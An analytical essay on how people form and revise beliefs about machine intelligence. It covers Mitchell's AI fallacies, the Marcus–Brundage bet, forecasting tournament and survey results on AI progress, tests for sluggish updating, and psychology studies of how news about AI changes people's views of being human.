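The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that most successes in AI should hardly move a sceptic. He used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that AI research lies on a continuum with intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement is progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Monkeys would climb trees whether or not climbing could ever get them to the moon, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, and seeing more monkeys climb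 adds almost no evidence.

Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon is fair to Deep Blue, whose method was good for chess and little else. It is less fair to language models, because a single trained system can now write code, prove theorems and play unfamiliar games. The comparison also assumes that learning systems will stop short of intelligence, which nobody has proved. Dreyfus did say he expected AI to get stuck on common sense, which at least gives researchers something to test.

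In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) blames four fallacies, including the first-step fallacy, for AI's repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment. She argues that they mislead experts as well as the public.

The second fallacy Mitchell describes is to assume that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests and at checkers long before they could see and move like a one-year-old. Our abilities to see and move evolved over a very long time, so we use them without noticing how difficult these tasks are. When the sceptic estimates how likely an unintelligent machine is to prove a theorem, she probably thinks of how hard the theorem would be for a person, so her estimate may be far too low. But this mistake can also favour sceptics. Mitchell listed conversational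 companions among the technologies that had proved much harder to build than people expected, and ChatGPT came out the following year.

Her third concerns names. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about researchers who called the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested that they call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood. Benchmarks have the same problem. When systems beat the human scores on tests with "reading comprehension" or "question answering" in their names, journalists reported that computers were getting better than people at reading. In one of these tests, the system only had to pick out the words in a paragraph that answered a question. The sceptic might give an unintelligent system a 10 per cent chance of "comprehending" and an 80 per cent chance of picking out the right words, though the test is the same.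 Names such as "autocomplete" and "parrot" can instead lead her to underestimate a system.

The fourth fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell's example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. She objects that this leaves out the body. She cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people's abstract ideas depend on the systems they use to perceive and move, and that emotions and social life are part of how they think. This evidence is about human intelligence, and other kinds might work differently. A robot that learned through its own body would also be using machine learning, so the argument supports scepticism about only some machine learning methods.

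Mitchell doesn't conclude that intelligent machines are impossible. The fallacies she describes are mostly reasons for a sceptic to give a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.05 before a test, and to change their mind slowly when a machine passes. They don't justify keeping the same view after many passes on very different kinds of test.

### Certainty and foreseeable changes of mind

If the sceptic were completely certain, nothing could change her mind, not even a machine that did everything she had ever asked for. She would give the claim that she is wrong a probability of 0, and 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still 0. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* treats this as the extreme case of a person who clings to a false belief while reasoning correctly from it. If she were instead 99.9999 per cent sure, then after 35 independent passes like the one above she would think it more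 likely than not that she was wrong.

Even an in-principle sceptic, who is making a claim about what is possible rather than a forecast, should leave some probability for an error in her argument, because people make mistakes in proofs and in philosophical arguments. The proof that human-like learning is intractable, for example, had a gap that its authors and reviewers missed. An enthusiast who is certain that enough computing power will produce intelligence should also allow for error.

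A sceptic should also consider the progress she expects to see. In a 2023 essay about the dangers of AI, Carlsmith noticed that people became much more worried whenever a better model came out, even if they had expected one. He argued that if you can foresee evidence and how you will respond to it, you should adjust your beliefs now.

This doesn't mean that we can never predict which way we'll move. In the example, the sceptic thinks the system has a 63 per cent chance of passing, so she expects to lose some confidence. She also gives it a 37 per cent chance of failing, which would move her further in the other direction. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly the 90 per cent she started with:

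$$0.63 \times 85.7\% + 0.37 \times 97.3\% \approx 90\%$$

A sceptic's present confidence that machine learning can't produce real intelligence should equal the average of the confidence levels she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she thinks it 80 per cent likely that a learning system will run a research laboratory by itself within five years. Her confidence would fall to 50 per cent if this happened and rise to 95 per cent if it didn't. It should then be 59 per cent today, because 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 95 = 59. If it is still 90 per cent, she hasn't fully accounted for evidence she already expects to see.

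Carlsmith uses the same rule to show that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that a belief of theirs will become *x* times as probable. The sceptic gives herself a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so she shouldn't think it more than 20 per cent likely that this figure will ever reach 50 per cent. Carlsmith had broken the rule himself when he once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent and the chance that people would build the relevant systems by then at 65 per cent. Together these estimates implied that, faced with such systems, he would be about 92 per cent sure that there would be no catastrophe. He realised that he would be less sure than that, and that his 5 per cent was too low.

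The essayist Freddie deBoer follows a different rule. deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously when people can show him the effects now, and not while they only predict them. That is a good defence against salesmen. But it works as a general rule only for someone who doesn't expect to see the effects. If deBoer thought a demonstration was likely next year, he would already have a reason to change his mind. (He presumably doesn't, since he was offering to bet against one.)

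A sceptic who expects to change her mind later shouldn't change it now if she thinks the later change would be a mistake. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to think so now. A sceptic might likewise expect to be won over by a warm, fluent machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary was by ELIZA, and think she would be wrong to be persuaded. Carlsmith accepts that we have to judge whether our later selves will be better informed or only more impressed. The sceptic can make that judgement in advance by writing down which experiences she would count as evidence and which she would distrust.

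### Saying it beforehand

It is better still for a sceptic to write the test down in public, because other people can then hold her to it. Both sides could have done this with ARC-AGI-3. In March 2026, when the leading systems still scored close to zero, a sceptic could have published her estimate of the chance of a score above 50 per cent within a year. GPT-6 Astra passed that mark by September, but its score depended heavily on the software around it, so she would have needed to name the software as well as the score and the date, and to say what a pass would show.

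Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that the State of AI Report, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, includes a prediction that can't fail because it has no definition. Benaich has a better record of honesty than most forecasters, since he grades the report's predictions each year. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But the last of the nine new predictions is simply "AGI 2027". Without a definition of AGI, Benaich could claim success in 2027 for almost any impressive system, and a critic could deny it.

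People who accept a bet have to agree on its terms. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his claims about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, and he had not replied when they wrote. Two years later, Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that he offered another bet and an investor proposed raising the stake to $10 million. A refusal is weak evidence that Musk doubted his forecast, since he had many other reasons to ignore a challenge.

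Marcus did find an opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. In shortened form, they are:

1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its characters and plot.
2. Do the same for a new novel, including what the text only implies.
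3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries with no invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer prize.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar.
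9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel prize.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. Judges chosen by both men will decide whether it has succeeded, and may take months. They can count a task as done if it is feasible at modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count. The tasks leave out physical work such as cooking, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. After a mathematician raised concerns about the last task, the two men made it easier. The AI must now convert 20 out of 20 papers that rely only on results already in computer libraries.

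If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those odds, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he is more than 91 per cent sure of winning, while Marcus needs only a 9 per cent chance. Both men point out that the odds therefore show much more about Brundage's confidence than about Marcus's. Each has also promised to donate his full amount even if he wins, so the bet mainly puts their reputations at risk.

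They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A win for Marcus would be much weaker evidence against it, because an AI can miss only two tasks and so must succeed at one or more of the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which hardly any person could do. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Another forecast on the site put the chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030 at 99 per cent, so doubts about AI's ability to read can't explain much of why Marcus was favoured.

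According to a Physics Forums discussion, *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is one of the two parties, and the judges will decide. The tasks about games and proofs look closest to being achieved, given Astra's results on unfamiliar games and how much mathematics models have written in Lean. But ARC's games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and writing a new proof in Lean is a different job from translating 20 existing papers without a single failure.

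## How well have forecasters kept up with progress?

Marcus and Brundage may not learn who won their bet until 2028, but researchers have collected forecasts about AI from thousands of other people, and many of those can already be checked. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at exams and mathematics. The pioneers of the 1950s and 1960s expected AI to progress faster than it did.

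### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest scientific problems in about 1978. By 1970 he was predicting an "ultraintelligent machine" for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years before.

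Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such predictions to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate the early hype. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless enough to call Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. But in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. (This doesn't make his prediction modest. He was discussing which jobs would still be worth giving to people, and he may have thought that machines could do all of them.)

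Other researchers were more cautious. A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would match the intelligence of an adult human. About 27 per cent said within 20 years, 32 per cent said 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent said more than 50. Even by generous standards, the majority who expected it by 2022 were too early, though many were off by much less than Simon.

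After about 1973, few experts suggested that human-level machines would arrive soon, and some older researchers warned younger ones not to overclaim. This caution was reasonable, because when people in a field keep announcing something decades too early, we should discount their next announcement. But the early failures came from a narrow group. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one collection came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, or people interviewed by one person in 2011 and 2012. Simon also worked mainly on programs with hand-written rules, so his failed forecasts are weaker evidence about systems that learn.

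### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 people about threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. They included experts on these subjects and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments had been unusually accurate.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

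| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Something with a probability of 2.3 per cent should happen about once in 43 times, so one surprise like the olympiad doesn't make someone a bad forecaster. The four surprises together are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models caused all of them. Someone could reasonably have thought that models probably wouldn't improve so quickly, and then have been wrong about all four outcomes at once. (The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.) Treating the outcomes as independent would therefore exaggerate how badly the forecasters did. It would give the four a joint chance of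 about 1 in 32,000 using the superforecasters' probabilities, and about 1 in 500 using those of the experts, who were also surprised, but less.

The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both climate technology and AI, so we can't fairly attribute their caution to a prejudice against machines. Their forecasts were more accurate than the experts' on climate technology but less accurate on AI, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

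Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly, which suits simple rules.

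Extending a trend in AI is harder than it sounds, because we have to decide what kind of trend it is. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2 to 4 per cent in three months. If it keeps gaining 2 points a quarter, it will reach 14 per cent after five more quarters. But scores often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of solving a problem grow by a roughly constant factor each quarter. Going from 2 to 4 per cent roughly doubles the odds, and five more doublings would take the score to about 57 per cent over the same period. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) blames some of his low forecasts on not having fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20.

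### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, the publication AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict where AI would be at the end of the year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Question | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
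| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

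The forecasters were very close on research and mathematics, a little too high on software and much too low on cybersecurity. Epoch AI read the reasons some of them gave and suggests that they failed to extend existing trends, or expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores that might alarm people.

Forecasters made their biggest mistake on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an old starting figure from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the true figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Forecasters were also overconfident about it. Some respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the right answer. Only 58 per cent of the revenue ranges did, compared with 87 per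 cent of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to about 25 per cent. The median forecast for the end of the year was about 30 per cent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 per cent above it afterwards, so these forecasters changed their minds quickly but slightly too much.

The forecasters AI Digest recruited, mainly through social media and its newsletter, were not typical of experts, let alone of the public. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Those who gave later dates for such machines did slightly better at predicting the next year's benchmark scores, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39 per cent of the time if the two groups were equally good.

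Experts chosen for their standing in the field have often been further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would reach 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He says this was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI passed 32 per cent a year early. Several months before the panel answered, AI Digest's readers had predicted 40 per cent for the end of 2025.

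The panel also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test then had only 15 hard problems and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, but none had solved more than one.

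The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem of the kind that carries a $1 million prize in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than two years after the survey. Todd himself had put the chance of such an achievement by the end of 2027 at only 7 per cent. When Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted it in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

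Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI over the previous 18 months, except company leaders, who were a little too optimistic. He chose the examples himself, so his article is a less reliable guide than a tournament that fixed its questions in advance. He does include correct forecasts, such as most forecasters' expectation that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd also reports that events have so far moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress that many people found absurd.

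### Who changed their minds?

Researchers need to ask the same people the same question twice to find out whether they revise their views. LEAP has done this with a question about how important AI will be in 2040. It uses the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panellists assign a probability to each level, and the institute calculates each person's average level, weighted by those probabilities.

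The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with the same people's answers from April and May 2026.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the gap between them, as we would hope from good forecasters after a year in which AI beat most expectations. The public hardly moved. Individual answers changed more than these averages show. Among the experts and superforecasters, 15 per cent raised their answer by more than a whole level and 11 per cent lowered it by as much.

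A small change in someone's views doesn't necessarily mean that they failed to learn. The average expert already expected AI to be nearly as important as electricity, and someone who had expected rapid progress would have had little reason to change their views when it came.

Their short-term forecasts are easier to criticise. In the same survey, they also forecast METR's time horizon, but for 80 per cent success instead of 50. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

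Two later waves asked about other topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey that closed in June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The superforecasters said 70 per cent and the public 35. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the next survey, which closed in July. Experts predicted an American life expectancy of 95 years in 2100 if AI improves rapidly by 2030, and 85 if it improves slowly. There are no earlier answers to compare these forecasts with, so they don't show whether anyone revised their views.

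Critics have also found problems with how LEAP words its questions. An early wave described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each as the best description of what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, so the average expert's answer of 23 per cent for rapid progress became a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But two panellists can give the same answer while disagreeing about how likely rapid progress is. A panellist who is certain that 40 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" and 60 per cent "moderate" will answer 40 per cent for "rapid", though she is sure that most people will reject it. Someone who thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that everybody will choose "rapid" will also answer 40 per cent. The institute's *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI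 Panel* now carries a correction, made after a blogger called titotal explained the error.

The "slow" scenario was also fairly ambitious, with AI able to do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. The institute's researchers replied that anyone who expected less could still choose "slow" as the closest match. That is true, but calling so much progress "slow" might encourage people to expect more.

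*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios but avoided the first problem by asking people for their own probability of each scenario. On average, economists gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid progress.

### Dates that move

The best-known AI forecasts are dates, and they can be misleading. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release, that date was 2047. But when AI Impacts asked other researchers in the 2023 survey about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The difference in wording moved the date by 69 years, about five times as much as the 13-year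 shift between surveys.

A forecast date can also jump when someone has barely changed her mind. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 49 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and that if it doesn't, it will take until after 2080. Her median date is then after 2080. If her 49 per cent rises to 51, her median moves to 2040 or earlier, a shift of more than 40 years.

Forecast dates sometimes move later too. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system fell by decades in the early 2020s, then moved somewhat later during 2025, although models kept improving. This could be a sensible correction by people who had expected even faster progress. It could also reflect only the passage of time. If a forecaster gives AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year until it does, her median date is always about six and a half years away. Each year without AGI moves that date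 a year later, even though her view of how fast AI is improving hasn't changed.

### A test for changing your mind too slowly

We can sometimes tell that people are revising too slowly without knowing what they should believe. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that a person who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be getting more certain. If *p* is the probability she gives to something, they measure how far her beliefs move and how uncertain she is as follows:

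$$\text{movement} = \sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{uncertainty} = p(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when *p* is one half, and zero when *p* is 0 or 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if someone follows Bayes' rule and starts with accurate probabilities, her movement on average equals the fall in her uncertainty.

They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 0.25, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.25², or 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 1 or 0, a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

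Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.5 and goes up to 1 in five steps of 0.1. Each step adds 0.01 to her movement, for a total of 0.05, while her uncertainty falls by 0.25. If she had gone straight from 0.5 to 1, her movement would have been 0.25. She seems to have seen which way the evidence pointed but updated too slowly.

But one question can't prove that a forecaster is sluggish, because creeping upwards is sometimes exactly right. One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, so each quiet week makes his victory a little more likely. If an observer's probability starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 after each of five quiet weeks, her movement is only 0.05 in the half of such elections that he wins. In the other half, a gaffe drops her probability to zero, and these falls bring the average movement up to 0.25. We can therefore call someone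 sluggish only if her beliefs creep like this over many questions and sudden falls are too rare to balance the creeping.

When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, they found the opposite problem. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 per cent too much. This doesn't show that forecasters also overreact to news about AI. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, so the same person could overreact to a minor news story and underreact to a breakthrough. (The AI Digest forecasters don't fit this neatly, since they overreacted slightly to o3, which was hardly weak evidence.)

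To apply the test to AI, researchers would need the same people's probabilities on many yes-or-no questions, collected repeatedly until the answers were known. LEAP could eventually provide this if it keeps repeating questions, but its two readings of the ten-level scale are far too few. Expected dates aren't enough by themselves either. A move from 0.1 to 0.9 is large because probabilities only run from 0 to 1, but dates have no such limits. Whether a shift of 13 years is too large depends on how uncertain the person was before, which we can't infer from a single date.

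The test also doesn't measure accuracy. If a superforecaster had kept her forecast for olympiad gold at 2.3 per cent until the day it happened, her belief would have moved by about 0.95 while her uncertainty fell by only 0.02. The test would count this as far too much movement, although most people would say she had been too slow to update.

### What a forecast of a score leaves out

The superforecasters' low estimate of the chance that a machine would win olympiad gold doesn't show that they were sceptical about machine intelligence, and their mistake doesn't refute anyone who is. None of the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament was about whether such a machine would be intelligent. A follower of Searle, who thinks even a perfect performance wouldn't show understanding, could have put the chance of gold at 95 per cent. Someone who was sure that machines would eventually think could have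 put it at 2 per cent because she expected gold to take another twenty years.

People can also agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. In early 2026, Erdil expected AGI to take decades and Lifland expected it much sooner. An important reason was that they disagreed about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views about the effects of very capable AI, and less because they had different views about how soon it would arrive.

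A more relevant question from the 2022 tournament, still open, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the domain experts 9 per cent. But his affirmation would be only one man's judgement, and it would concern AGI rather than understanding.

A failed forecast does count against a sceptic when it followed from her view. If she gave olympiad gold a low chance because she thought language models could only repeat solutions they had read, a gold medal on new problems is evidence against her reason as well as her forecast. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they didn't seem good at producing new insights at the edge of human knowledge. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he wrote that their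 solutions to open mathematical problems had shown they could produce such insights, and that AI forecasters were now close to the best people. He has been working with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he isn't a neutral judge. But in September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

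De Neufville gave a reason for his doubts, so we can see which result undermined it. Most surveys record a number from each person, and any questions about reasons are optional. Researchers who want to learn about belief in machine intelligence would also have to ask respondents what a given score would show.

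## Why do people keep their beliefs as machines improve?

A person can keep a belief about machine intelligence for good reasons, such as a well-founded doubt about a test. But writers have proposed causes that have little to do with the evidence, such as wounded pride and difficulty grasping fast growth. Researchers have measured a few of these causes in people's reactions to AI. They have studied others only in politics, markets or laboratory games, and some are just plausible guesses.

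### Turing's two explanations

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think. He thought that fear lay behind one of them, the "heads in the sand" objection that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that this feeling affects most people who consider the question, and intellectuals most of all, because they value thinking highly and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't try to refute the objection and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

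His other explanation was induction, or generalising from experience. People who told him that a machine could never be kind, fall in love or enjoy strawberries and cream rarely gave a reason. Turing guessed they were thinking of the machines they knew. Anyone in 1950 had seen thousands of machines, nearly all built for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, so it was natural to conclude that machines have to be like that. He compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

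Turing had no data for either explanation, but they imply different reactions to better machines. People who doubt machines because they have seen only limited ones should change their minds after using a better one, while people who doubt machines out of fear might resist harder.

### Reading about AI and reading about trees

In 2023 the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin published five studies, with 5,111 participants, that tested something close to Turing's first explanation. They had noticed that when people discussed AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, they often brought up what it still couldn't do.

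*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes a study that began with a list of ten human attributes that AI seemed to share, such as using logic and language, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as having beliefs, a personality or a sense of humour. When 200 people rated humans and AI on each attribute, they rated humans higher on all 20, but by much less on the shared ones. In the main experiment, about 800 other people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did.

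Simmons doesn't give the size of the shift, and it could have been small. With about 400 people in each group, a gap of a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant. With a gap that small, a randomly chosen reader of the AI article would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the tree article about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the articles made no difference.

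The other experiments dealt with rival explanations, including that thinking of any non-human thing in human terms has this effect, and that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect persisted, and merely mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce it.

Santoro and Monin named their finding the "AI Effect", but it differs from the older complaint of that name. They expected participants to downgrade logic and language because machines had mastered them, but participants didn't. The ratings were also about being human, not about being intelligent. Somebody could decide that love matters more to being human than logic does and still think a machine is intelligent. So the experiments are decent evidence that news about AI makes people emphasise what sets them apart, and much weaker evidence that it makes them redefine intelligence.

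Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Writing for the psychology society SPSP, they wondered whether regular users would still feel threatened. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people about the ability to act and the ability to feel, before and after they read a language model's answers. According to a summary under the same title by pilyoung, a developmental psychologist, the 133 participants read ChatGPT's replies to difficult questions. Afterwards they rated their own abilities higher but considered both abilities less unique to humans.

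We wouldn't expect the drop in perceived uniqueness if people always defended human uniqueness against machines. But the two sets of results can both be right, because a person might come to see feelings as less unique to humans and also more essential to being human. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of reading the answers from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

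The kind of machine may also affect how people see themselves. PsyPost reports experiments in which people who saw an emotional, dancing robot then thought of human beings as more mechanical or animal-like. When the robot supposedly had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, they saw people as more human instead. Perhaps we set ourselves apart from machines mainly when they seem alien.

People's beliefs about machines can also affect how good a machine's work seems to them. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reviews two experiments, with 50 and 372 participants, in which listeners heard the same music under different descriptions. They liked it less and found it less moving when they believed that an AI had made it, as *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* reports, and the effect was stronger among those who regarded creativity as uniquely human. If something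 similar happens when people judge an essay or an argument, a sceptic's prior counts twice, once as her starting point and again when she decides how good the evidence is. (Music may be a special case, because it is reasonable to care who is expressing a feeling. It makes no sense to find a proof less valid because of who wrote it.)

### Too little from strong evidence, too much from weak

These experiments show that beliefs shift, but not whether they shift by the right amount. Augenblick and colleagues could check the amount because they had fixed the right answer themselves. They used a version of an old experiment in which people see a chip drawn from one of two bags and say which bag it probably came from. The colours may be mixed almost equally in both bags, so that a chip reveals little, or very differently, so that it reveals a lot. In the simplest version, 500 people faced 16 strengths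 of evidence. On average, their answers fitted this formula:

$$\hat{S} = 0.88 \times S^{0.76}$$

*S* is the true strength of the evidence, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and *Ŝ* is the strength that people acted on. Suppose the chip is nine times as likely to come from one bag as from the other. Someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 90, but the formula predicts that she will move only to about 83, as if the ratio were 5. It also predicts that evidence that should move her from 50 to 51 per cent will move her to nearly 52. The predicted response is correct when the ratio is about 1.8.

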